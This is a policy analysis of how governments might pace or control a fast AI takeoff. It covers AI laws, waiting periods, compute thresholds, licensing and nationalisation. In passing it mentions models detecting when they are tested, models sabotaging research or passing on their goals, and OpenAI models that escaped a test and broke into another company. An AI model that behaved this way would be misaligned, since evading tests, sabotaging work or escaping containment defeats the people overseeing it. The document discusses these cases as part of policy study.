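The legally binding duties come from the European Union and the American states. The table lists the laws' dates and main terms as enacted.

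| Law | Start date | Developers covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Strictest duties for models presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents, send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
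| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours |

In December 2026, the European and Californian duties already applied, and New York's were a few weeks away. None of the three laws requires a licence before training. The European Commission has the strongest remedy because it can order a model off the EU market, but a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory may fall outside the EU AI Act. California's law covers internal deployment, but the state receives only a summary of the company's own assessment.

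A duty to publish a safety framework is also easy to satisfy on paper. Zvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate safety policy for its own use. A company's own policy may be stricter than the law, so keeping a separate one isn't evidence of bad faith. But a regulator who reads only the legal document would not know how the company makes its decisions.

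### Bans, licences and a power to block

Several members of Congress want to intervene much earlier. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September, and both versions went to committee. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, the House bill covers AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations). It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and prohibit anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system, or deploying an unreleased one, until the department was fully staffed and had made the required safety rules. The bill would also ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses people in most intellectual fields or can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could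 face up to 20 years in prison.

Because the pause would begin before training, it could prevent a takeoff as well as interrupt one. It would have no fixed end, and its length would depend on how quickly the government hired people and wrote rules. The 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents still had no settled definitions after four years, and a pause that long would outlast most of the takeoffs that the AI Futures Project considers likely. A president could shorten the pause by rushing the rules or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

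Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, planned a bill aimed more narrowly at self-improvement. According to a summary he shared in September, the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves (Stan, 2026, *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*). The agency would license both training and deployment and place auditors inside every frontier developer. The bill would also make it a crime for staff to disable a kill switch.

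The difficulty with a ban on self-improvement is deciding what counts. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its own systems, so under a broad definition the company would already be breaking the law. A narrow definition would cover only models that build their successors without any human involvement, and no company would break the ban until a takeoff was well advanced.

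Anthropic's chief executive proposed a way around that problem on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and sets out five principles for legislation:

- Developers would assess a model's risks each time they began to train it or use it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and officials could block training, internal deployment or release.
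- Every frontier developer would give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
- A newly trained model that was significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to improve future frontier models.
- Developers could not go past certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

These principles cover all three stages. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that a qualified agency such as CAISI would set the capability levels, and that the essay proposes no specific values for them.

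Khanna's licence would stop a developer from starting until the agency approves, while Amodei's power to block would let the developer go ahead unless the agency objects in time. A slow agency would therefore delay developers under a licence but let dangerous models through under a power to block. If the agency needed four months to assess each model, licensing could hold up most of a six-month takeoff. With a power to block, the agency might reach its first decision after the company had moved on to the next model. In ordinary times, however, a slow licensing agency would hold back harmless models too.

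### What a waiting period would do

The waiting period is Amodei's most precise proposal, and it would apply at the most important stage of a takeoff. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. How well it would work depends mainly on what researchers do while they wait.

Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days, and each model normally starts helping with the next one immediately. If research stops until the wait is over, a 60-day wait lengthens the cycle to 180 days and a 90-day wait to 210. But the company would more likely carry on with its previous model. In that case the wait costs only the difference in speed between the two models:

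new cycle = 120 + wait × (1 − 1/s)

Here *s* is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. If the new model doubles the speed, a project that would take 120 days with it takes 150 days after a 60-day wait. Researchers using the old model get through 30 days' worth of the work during the wait, and the remaining work takes 90 days once the new model is available.

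| During the wait, researchers | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop work on the next model | 120 days | 180 days | 210 days |
| Use the old model; the new one is 2 times as fast | 120 days | 150 days | 165 days |
| Use the old model; the new one is 1.5 times as fast | 120 days | 140 days | 150 days |
| Use the old model; the new one is no faster | 120 days | 120 days | 120 days |

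Over a year, the company would finish about three models with no wait, or two with a 60-day wait that stopped research. If it kept working with the old model during the wait, and each new model doubled its speed, it would finish about 2.4.

The formula also supports Amodei's comparison with a control rod. The wait has little effect when each model is only slightly better than the last, and a much larger effect when the improvements are large. The effect also grows as the cycle gets shorter. If AI cut the cycle to 30 days and a company kept up that pace, a 60-day wait would leave its researchers using models two generations behind its newest.

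Forecasters have also simulated the proposal more fully, with research speeding up as the models improve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that the delay is limited because, as in the formula, research continues with a model only slightly behind the newest. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff, so their agreement is unsurprising, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide.

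The government would need roughly four months to set up a new review process by executive action, so a 60-day wait could determine whether an agency is ready in time. But 60 days is far too short for a new statute, and well short of the extra year or two that Amodei himself, in his September essay, thought could greatly reduce the danger. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the proposed waits are too short to stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

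Congress could choose a longer wait, and Amodei would let an agency extend it substantially. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting companies automate their research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. If a new generation arrived every four months, the models doing the research would always be two or three generations behind the newest one. An older model would also be less able to sabotage the research or pass its own goals on to its successor.

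Two details of the rule would determine whether even a long wait worked. The rule would apply to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might make many small improvements and argue that none was significant. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait would cover them all. Safety research would be exempt, but the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Anthropic has begun testing a 14-day version of the wait, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety. Evaluators inside the company could check those decisions, but a law would need to give them records of which model did which work.

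### Counting chips and operations

A general rule needs a test of which models it covers. Lawmakers often use the amount of compute that went into training, because officials can estimate it before anyone knows what the model will be able to do:

operations = chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds of training

A cluster of 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible figure for Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. The chips would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and draw more than ten megawatts of power, so they would be hard to hide. Officials could look for large data centres in chip sales records, electricity contracts and cloud companies' accounts, and then ask the owners what they were running.

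A training-compute threshold works well for finding companies to regulate but less well for judging models. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations is already low for a frontier developer. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about twice that. Better methods also let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need about a third of that next year, and a fixed threshold would miss it.

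The House bill would have the new department's secretary adjust the threshold every year, which might be far too slow during a takeoff. If automated research cut the necessary compute tenfold every six months, then by the next annual review, matching the ability of a model trained at today's threshold would take only 10²³ operations. The same 10,000 chips could do that in about seven hours. Lowering the threshold to match would cover many companies and universities whose work has nothing to do with a takeoff.

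Training compute also doesn't measure what happens after training. A company with a strong model can run thousands of copies as researchers, and their work adds nothing to that model's training compute. The copies might spend months testing ideas in small experiments, each below the threshold. Companies could keep looking for better training methods this way even during the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, unless the separate restrictions on systems that help create superintelligence stopped them. Once the pause ended, they could use everything they had learned.

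One remedy, proposed by Lifland and colleagues, is to limit how a company uses its total compute. Their example would require a developer to devote at least 70% of its compute to running models for customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including making models more capable. To spare auditors from arguing over what counts as safety research, the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that research. It would then have little reason to pass off capability research as safety research, because competitors could read it. Auditors would still need deep access, because nobody can tell from outside a data centre whether its chips are running models for customers or training a new one.

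A limit on compute would have to be severe to slow a takeoff much. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in ability takes several times as much compute as the one before, so a company that gave up a large share of its compute would fall behind less than people might expect. That is reassuring for Americans who fear that any limit would give China the lead.

Amodei would rather limit abilities than compute. Such limits would automatically account for better methods, but someone has to measure the abilities, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested basing limits partly on the text-prediction scores that the company published in November. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would help, though developers could game it. For example, a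 company could train a model never to use the letter Z, which would make it predict ordinary text badly but might leave it extremely capable.

No measure looks good enough on its own. Officials can use compute to decide which companies to watch, but during the takeoff itself they would have to rely mainly on limits on abilities or research use.

### Would the leading companies write the rules?

Amodei's essay drew an immediate objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Le Pogam argued that rules aimed at companies with many lawyers would let those companies write the rules and shut out everyone behind them. Le Pogam also complained that the essay discussed at length how to make AI trustworthy but ignored how to keep regulators trustworthy, even though they would have the power to shut AI down.

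Amodei's rules would be less of a barrier to newcomers than they might seem, because they would cover only frontier companies. Argil would not have to comply unless it began training frontier models, and by then it would be spending far more on chips than on legal work. The waiting period might even help challengers if the agency compared each new model with the best in the industry, because the leader would have to wait while a company that was only catching up would not. If the agency compared each model with the same company's earlier ones, both would wait.

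There is better evidence that incumbents influence what the rules contain. According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised Amodei's essay in a post on X but objected that Anthropic had used its influence to support only one federal bill, a draft that the industry wrote in October. It would have overridden some state laws and prevented the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed imminent catastrophic harm. The draft mostly limited the government's power over companies already at the frontier, whereas an industry trying to keep out start-ups would have asked for expensive requirements. The greater danger is that incumbents will make the rules too weak to matter in a takeoff. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project similarly warn that case-by-case approval could let companies continue dangerously with official endorsement.

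Lawmakers can limit AI companies' influence on the rules by seeking advice from others. Khanna says he based his bill on talks with nonprofits, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rather than on what AI executives wanted. Amodei himself argues that a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not shield a company from lawsuits. If both provisions became law, a weak federal rule would do less damage.

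If the companies set the pace among themselves, incumbents would still help make the rules, and the arrangement may be illegal. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could treat an agreement between competitors to slow development as a restriction on output under the Sherman Act, the main American competition law. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination of this kind. A law requiring every frontier developer to slow down would avoid most of that risk, because the companies would be complying with the law rather than agreeing among themselves.

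Le Pogam's complaint about officials is harder to answer, especially after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. An official with a grudge could use a licence to hold up one company's models while approving its competitor's. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions, but Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of assessing risk is so immature. Lifland and colleagues would ideally like a ceiling on risk, such as a less than 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, with outside assessors deciding whether a company was under it. A company that stayed just below that ceiling for a year would still run a risk of about 11%. They concede that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse or mishandle such a rule more easily, because it depends so much on judgement. A fixed wait or a fixed share of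 compute leaves officials less room for favouritism, so those cruder rules would probably be safer for a developer out of favour with the administration.

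## Nationalisation and partial ownership

Licences, waiting periods and bans all leave AI companies in private hands. A government could go further by taking over a developer or acquiring part of it, and by late 2026 politicians in both American parties were discussing versions of this. This is usually called nationalisation, a term that, according to The Cairo Review, can obscure as much as it clarifies. One problem is that it covers both ownership, a claim on a company's profits and value, and control, the power to decide what the company does. A government can have a lot of one and very little of the other.

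### Owning and controlling

In August 2025 the US government bought 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion without taking a seat on its board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Treasury gains if Intel does well, but Intel's managers still decide what to build.

When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the US government demanded a "golden share", which gives its holder a veto over certain decisions. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* reports that the veto covers moving the company's legal home abroad, cutting planned investment and relocating jobs. The administration has already used its position to stop US Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to the R Street Institute.

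In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, taking full control but no ownership. He ordered the existing managers to carry on, and his commerce secretary made the companies' presidents operating managers for the United States. The companies could keep paying dividends.

Control matters more than ownership in a takeoff. A government with 9.9% of a developer and no board seat could not stop a training run, but it could if it held a golden share with a veto over training. Ownership mainly decides who gets the money, although a government that owns a company outright can also keep control for longer.

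### Legal routes to a takeover

Truman seized the mills without authorisation from Congress, and the steel companies sued. A judge ruled for them on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended the ruling the same day. On 2 June the Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and found it in neither. The Court also held that being commander in chief did not entitle him to take private property to keep factories running.

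Youngstown is still the main obstacle to a president who wants to seize an AI company without Congress. But Truman held the steel mills for 55 days before he lost, and the courts moved unusually fast in that case. In a two-week takeoff, a president could seize a company unlawfully and keep control of it until the takeoff was over.

Two statutes also allowed Truman to make seizures under certain conditions. His lawyers admitted that he had not met those conditions, and called the procedure in one statute, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Congress let the Act's seizure power lapse the following year, as Spencer Ackerman notes in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. The other statute, the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in force. It lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses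 certain military orders, but only for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic programme. An AI model on general sale would not obviously qualify, though a version built for the Pentagon might.

Emergency laws are a weak substitute. The main one, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, is aimed at foreign threats. It lets a president freeze property in which foreigners have an interest, but has no provision for running an American company. Courts have also become less willing to find sweeping powers in vague laws. Rozenshtein points out that the Supreme Court relied on this principle when it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

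Congress could authorise a takeover. The justices who ruled against Truman called its power to set such policies "beyond question" and said that it could let the government take private property for public use. In September 2025, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require the Energy Department to test advanced AI systems and draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The bill would not authorise a takeover, but it would require the department to plan for one before a crisis, and planning is among the slowest parts of preparing for a takeover.

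The easiest way for the government to acquire shares in a company is to get the company to agree. Lawfare explains that several statutes on grants, contracts and foreign investment are broad enough to let officials accept shares, although almost none mentions shares. A company that has just handed over its shares is unlikely to sue, but somebody eventually would if officials regularly demanded shares in return for permits and contracts. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 may also limit this approach, because it forbids agencies to acquire a corporation to act as an agency unless Congress has specifically authorised it.

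### What the owners are owed

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property. Investors valued Anthropic at almost $2 trillion in November, and CoinGape reports that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. At those valuations, buying both would cost about $3.4 trillion, more than half of what the federal government collects in a year. The threat of seizure would push share prices down, but courts generally ignore changes in value that the taking itself causes.

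Ordering a company to stop work would probably cost the Treasury far less than taking it over. In 1951 the Supreme Court made the government cover losses that a coal company suffered while officials had possession of its mine during the Second World War. In 1958 it decided that the government owed nothing to owners whose gold mines it had ordered to close during the same war, because officials had never taken possession of the mines. Later rulings give owners somewhat better arguments for compensation, but officials still have a financial reason to restrict a developer before they nationalise it.

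A government might also copy a model's weights without taking over the company. Weights and training methods are probably trade secrets, which American courts treat as property. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) warns that rules forcing developers to disclose trade secrets to the public could violate the Constitution. Secretly copying weights for the government's own use would damage their commercial value less than public disclosure, so the government might owe less compensation.

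### What there is to seize

The weights are the easiest part of a lab to take, because officials need only a copy and enough chips to run it. But in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who did technical work at a frontier developer for several years, estimates that a seized model would fall behind its commercial rivals within a quarter. The model would also keep any refusals its developer had trained into it, so a military that wanted those removed would need people who knew how to retrain it.

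Data centres and chips keep their value longer, and a government could give them within weeks to another developer able to use them. But many do not belong to the companies that use them. Anthropic runs models on its partners' servers as well as its own, so if a government seized only Anthropic, Amazon and Google might still own much of the computing power.

Staff are the hardest part of a nationalised AI developer to keep, because a government can replace a chief executive but cannot force researchers to stay or to work 80 hours a week. Nobody knows a reliable method for building a frontier model, and jhallard describes developers relying on the judgement of a small number of specialists, many of them already rich. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors. Meta hired famous researchers with enormous pay packages and still had not rejoined the leading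 developers by early 2026.

From this, jhallard sketches how a gradual government takeover could defeat itself. The government forces the company to retrain a model, but the company delivers it late because staff have stopped working evenings. A few senior safety researchers resign. Investors price in political risk, the company struggles to pay for computing power it has already ordered, and the government rescues it in return for board seats. By then the best models are made elsewhere. The scenario is hypothetical and assumes that most staff side with management. If many of them agreed with the government, for example after a frightening accident, fewer would leave.

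Automation weakens the staff's position, as jhallard also acknowledges. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers can resist pressure that one run by 15 executives and many AI agents cannot, and governments have decades of practice at managing executives. Once a takeoff is under way, the model may do most of the research, and the weights and chips would be worth much more without the staff than they were before. A government that could not benefit from seizing a developer in early 2026 might be able to a year or two later.

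Resignations would still leave fewer people checking the models' work, the same danger that the June order created by barring foreign staff.

### Three earlier takeovers

By late 1917 American railways could not cope with wartime freight, and loaded wagons were backing up at the Atlantic ports. President Wilson took control of the railways on 28 December 1917 under a 1916 law. A federal agency ran them as one system, while the companies kept their property and received rent equal to their average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The government raised wages and fares, lost more than $1 billion, and returned the railways on 1 March 1920.

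The railway rent formula would give the owners of a frontier developer almost nothing, because shareholders value these companies for profits they expect later. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was heading for its first profitable quarter, a partial exception in an industry that was still losing money. The railways also did not need to keep improving. Officials could run much the same trains on the same track for 26 months, whereas a developer that stopped improving its models for that long would have nothing that customers or the military wanted.

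Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought home loans from lenders and sold them on to investors, and by the summer of 2008 they were close to collapse. On 13 July the Treasury asked Congress to add the power to support them to a housing bill that was already well advanced, and President Bush signed the bill on 30 July. On 6 September the companies' regulator took control of both and replaced their chief executives. The Treasury received the right to buy 79.9% of their common stock and eventually put in about $190 billion, which the companies have more than repaid in dividends. The mortgage market kept working, but the companies did not return to private control, and according to a 2025 Lawfare article, Trump was still talking about re-privatising them.

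The takeover came eight weeks after the request, far less than the 18 months a new statute might ordinarily need. This speed was possible because the bill was nearly finished, a specialist regulator already existed, and the companies needed money so badly that their boards did not resist. No regulator has the power to take over a frontier developer, and Anthropic has had no trouble finding investors, though a developer that ran out of money would be much more like Fannie Mae.

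On 9 June 1941, six months before the United States entered the Second World War, President Roosevelt sent about 2,500 soldiers to North American Aviation's factory in Inglewood, California, where a strike had stopped work on military aircraft. The strike collapsed within days, and the army returned the factory at the start of July. Robert Jackson defended the seizure as attorney general, but as a Supreme Court justice in 1952 he voted against Truman's seizure of the steel mills. He distinguished the two cases partly because North American was working under binding defence contracts, using machinery and materials the government owned.

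An AI developer with Pentagon contracts comes a little closer to Jackson's description than the steel companies did, but the government doesn't own its weights or most of its equipment. The aim of a seizure would also be different. Roosevelt wanted the same aircraft from the same workers under the same managers, and soldiers could secure that by clearing a picket line. In the dispute of early 2026, the refusal came from Anthropic's management, and the Pentagon wanted a product without the company's limits.

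### Soft nationalisation

Governments may never need to seize anything to gain control over AI. In their essay on soft nationalisation, Cheng and Katzke list thirteen sets of policy levers that would let the US government increase its control gradually, and they expect officials to combine these as worries about national security grow. The table shows the mildest and most severe levers in each set, and what the federal government had done by December 2026.

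| Levers | Mildest | Most severe | Used by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Access to monitoring data | Officials permanently inside the company | Voluntary testing |
| Management | Government advisers | Official approval of executives | Not at a frontier developer |
| Joint projects | One-off contracts | Merging laboratories into a federal agency | Contracts |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | A ban on research | Nothing binding |
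| Customers | Disclosure of main customers | Government as sole distributor | Yes: official list of approved users for Mythos 5 in June, since withdrawn |
| Uses | Reports of misuse | Government decides all uses | Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity |
| Compute | Reports on chips and clusters | State ownership of large clusters | Export controls on chips |
| Staff | Security clearances | Conscription of researchers | Clearances; foreign staff barred from two models for two weeks in June |
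| Research | Classification | State ownership of intellectual property | Export controls on two models in June, since withdrawn |
| Cybersecurity | Incident reports | Compulsory audits by government hackers | Voluntary commitments |
| Containment | Isolated test environments | An off switch in federal hands | No requirement |
| Shares | A minority stake | A full buyout | Intel and 40 other companies, but no frontier developer |
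| Profits | Stricter tax rules | Capped returns for investors | Nothing aimed at developers |

Most of these measures are near the mild end. The clearest exception was the approved list of users in June, a severe measure that Commerce withdrew within days. Cheng and Katzke describe government control that keeps growing, but so far it has both tightened and loosened.

A government could gain substantial control over a developer without owning it, for example through a permit system for compute. Suppose a company plans a 100-day training run on 200,000 rented chips. If the permit office allows it only 50,000, the run takes 400 days. If the office gives the other 150,000 to a competitor with the same plan, the competitor finishes in about 133 days. The first company still owns its weights and employs its staff, but officials have decided that its competitor will finish first. *Safety Features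 for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes the same point about a government project that monopolised computing resources. Everybody else would effectively be banned from frontier training, and the result would resemble nationalisation even though the government had not taken over any company.

A golden share gives the government a veto over some of a company's decisions. Officials need leverage to get one, and at US Steel they had it because the president could block the foreign purchase. A developer that sold a large stake to a foreign investor, or badly needed a federal permit, could face the same demand. The share's effect would depend on its terms. Few safety researchers would worry about a veto over releasing weights or moving data centres abroad, but a veto over cutting planned investment, like the one at US Steel, could be used against a developer that wanted to slow down. Officials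 might be able to stop it from spending six months studying a model instead of training the next one.

One reader objected that some of the mild levers, such as contracts and routine oversight, are ordinary regulation rather than soft nationalisation, and Cheng and Katzke agreed that the term fits some cases badly. Another thought they had underestimated the chance of full nationalisation, because a government frightened enough of superintelligence would find a way around the legal and economic obstacles. They replied that officials might take three to five years to become that worried, and would use milder levers in the meantime. This reply works for a slow takeoff, but in one lasting less than a year, officials might go from slight concern to alarm before they had tried most of those levers.

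### The ownership proposals of 2026

The Intel deal is the model for most of the American proposals. Trump called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over past ties to China, and days later announced that Tan had agreed to give the government a stake. The government paid for it mostly with grants it had already promised Intel for building chip factories. According to Lawfare, the deal gave Intel the money sooner and released it from many of its obligations to build the factories. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that the administration had stakes in 41 companies by late November 2026, all without approval from Congress, based on a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. It also reports that Trump was considering a stake in Nvidia.

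| Proposal | Size | What the companies would get | Power for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel deal, August 2025 | 9.9% | $8.9 billion and fewer obligations | No board seat |
| OpenAI's reported idea, July 2026 | 5% of each leading AI company | Nothing reported | None reported |
| Senator Sanders's levy, June 2026 | 50% of the largest AI companies | Nothing | Voting shares, board seats and the power to block decisions |

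The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated giving the US government a 5% stake in AI companies (Moon, 2026). In July, a source told Reuters that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration. That autumn, Trump told Time "I might" when asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. He flatly rejected nationalising frontier laboratories, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*.

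At the valuations of late 2026, 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI would be worth about $170 billion, or $500 for each American. Half would be worth about $1.7 trillion, or $5,000 each, if the announcement did not lower the price. For safety during a takeoff, the control that comes with the shares matters more than their value. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) reports that Sanders would give the government the power to "block decisions" it considers bad for citizens. His fund could therefore stop a training run or a release even if it never made any money.

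Sanders calls his levy a one-time tax, but The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that this makes no difference, because the government would be confiscating property and demanding control over it. It notes that the Supreme Court found a taking even when New York made a landlord accept a cable box on the roof. The argument is strong under current law, since a tax payable in voting shares is hard to tell apart from seizure. The blog considers Trump's use of subsidies and pressure also open to challenge, but less obviously unconstitutional. The proposal that gives the government the least control therefore has the best chance of surviving in court.

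### The argument over public ownership

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose public ownership if the two companies fail commercially. They point out that frontier models are expensive and lose their value within months, and that free competitors are only a few months behind. They would split each company in two, with national laboratories developing the models and local or regional utilities running the data centres under strict price rules. Congress would oversee the research, and researchers would earn civil-service pay.

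The proposal depends on a market rejection that had not happened by December. It is also poorly suited to a takeoff, because investors would be very unlikely to abandon a company whose models were about to transform the economy. Schneier and Sanders regard artificial general intelligence as a fanciful goal. Civil-service pay would drive out many of the people whose knowledge makes a developer valuable, though Schneier and Sanders are content to let them go.

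*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that the state should not wait for a crash to take over the companies, because a few very rich owners cannot be trusted with technology that their own staff think might kill everyone. Ackerman also objects to a draft law that Anthropic supports. By Ackerman's account, it would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing $1 billion of damage. When readers took the column for a call to rescue the industry, Ackerman replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, unlike the French shareholders whom the state paid generously in the 1980s.

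Taking the companies for nothing would violate the Fifth Amendment as courts now read it. In the earlier essay, Ackerman conceded that the Defense Production Act might not authorise outright nationalisation. He proposed a milder plan for a crash, in which officials could put failing companies into receivership or pay them only minimal compensation. The most practical suggestion is that Congress restore the seizure power it dropped in 1953, because this would remove much of the obstacle that Youngstown created.

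Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes even small government stakes in AI companies. He expects officials to start choosing which companies and ideas to support, and companies to compete for officials' favour instead of for customers. His example is airline regulation in the 1970s, when the economist Alfred Kahn found the Civil Aeronautics Board so captured by the airlines that he helped to abolish it. Thierer also fears for free speech, because a government that owns part of an AI company can influence what the company's models tell people.

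Thierer's argument from competition weakens in a takeoff, because if one developer gained a decisive strategic advantage, there would be no competition left for the government to spoil. The worry about political power becomes stronger, because whoever controlled the developer would control much more than a company. The Volokh Conspiracy warns progressives against giving a government powers over AI that they would not trust opponents such as Trump to use. David Sacks similarly warns conservatives about "Central Government AI". Neither warning shows that private owners would use such power better, and Ackerman's distrust of private owners has some support from AI companies' own employees.

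Socialists disagree about nationalising AI. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that AI is a weapon for cheapening labour and would remain one under public ownership. Fortune objected on financial grounds, calling a public stake in companies losing tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer".

A government stake could also weaken oversight. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS that a government with shares in the companies it regulates is like a referee with a personal interest in the teams. OpenAI's idea would therefore give Washington a reason to keep training going, but no reported power over how the company trains its models.

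## Would one national project make a fast takeoff safer?

A national project would end the race between a country's leading AI companies by merging their frontier work under state direction. If the government instead held 5% of each company, they would keep racing. Many takeoff forecasts end with a national project. A merger could allow more time for safety work, but it could also make rival states race harder and leave a very small group in charge of the most powerful technology in the world.

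### What Aschenbrenner predicted

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted, in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected companies to agree, under some pressure, to merge their efforts, without the government seizing their laboratories. Their relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and allied democracies would join.

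Aschenbrenner based this prediction on two cases in which officials did very little and then a great deal. In late February 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The government moved more slowly on the atomic bomb. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort did not start until December 1941. Aschenbrenner thinks AI will follow the same course once a frightening demonstration, or the discovery of Chinese spies in a laboratory, convinces Washington to act. The two cases show that such a reversal can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often it does, because he chose cases in which the government did eventually act.

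| What Aschenbrenner expected on the way to a project | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deep involvement of national security agencies | Begun: the NSA uses frontier models, and officials restricted two of them in June |
| Frightening demonstrations of what AI can do | Begun: OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into another company |
| Leading laboratories merge | No: they still compete, and Anthropic has sold shares to the public |
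| Trillions of dollars from Congress | No: private investors are paying for most of the construction |
| A coalition of democracies | No: the June order cut off allies' citizens along with everyone else's |

The idea has had official supporters. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. But Trump has rejected nationalising the laboratories. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei and Altman were asking for more state involvement without mentioning nationalisation.

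Funding gives the government less leverage than it did in the 1940s. At their peaks, the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each cost 0.4% of GDP, equivalent to about $100 billion a year today, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Alphabet alone expects to spend about twice that on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, so AI companies do not need government funding for their research.

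Aschenbrenner's clearest mistake was expecting open models, which anyone can download, to fade as companies guarded their methods. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a forum post grading his predictions, put the best of them only three to six months behind the frontier in mid-2026. If rivals can download something nearly as good within months, locking up the best weights only delays them. One reader replied that the gap was still big enough to sustain an arms race. That reply is stronger for a fast takeoff, because the whole takeoff could happen within three to six months.

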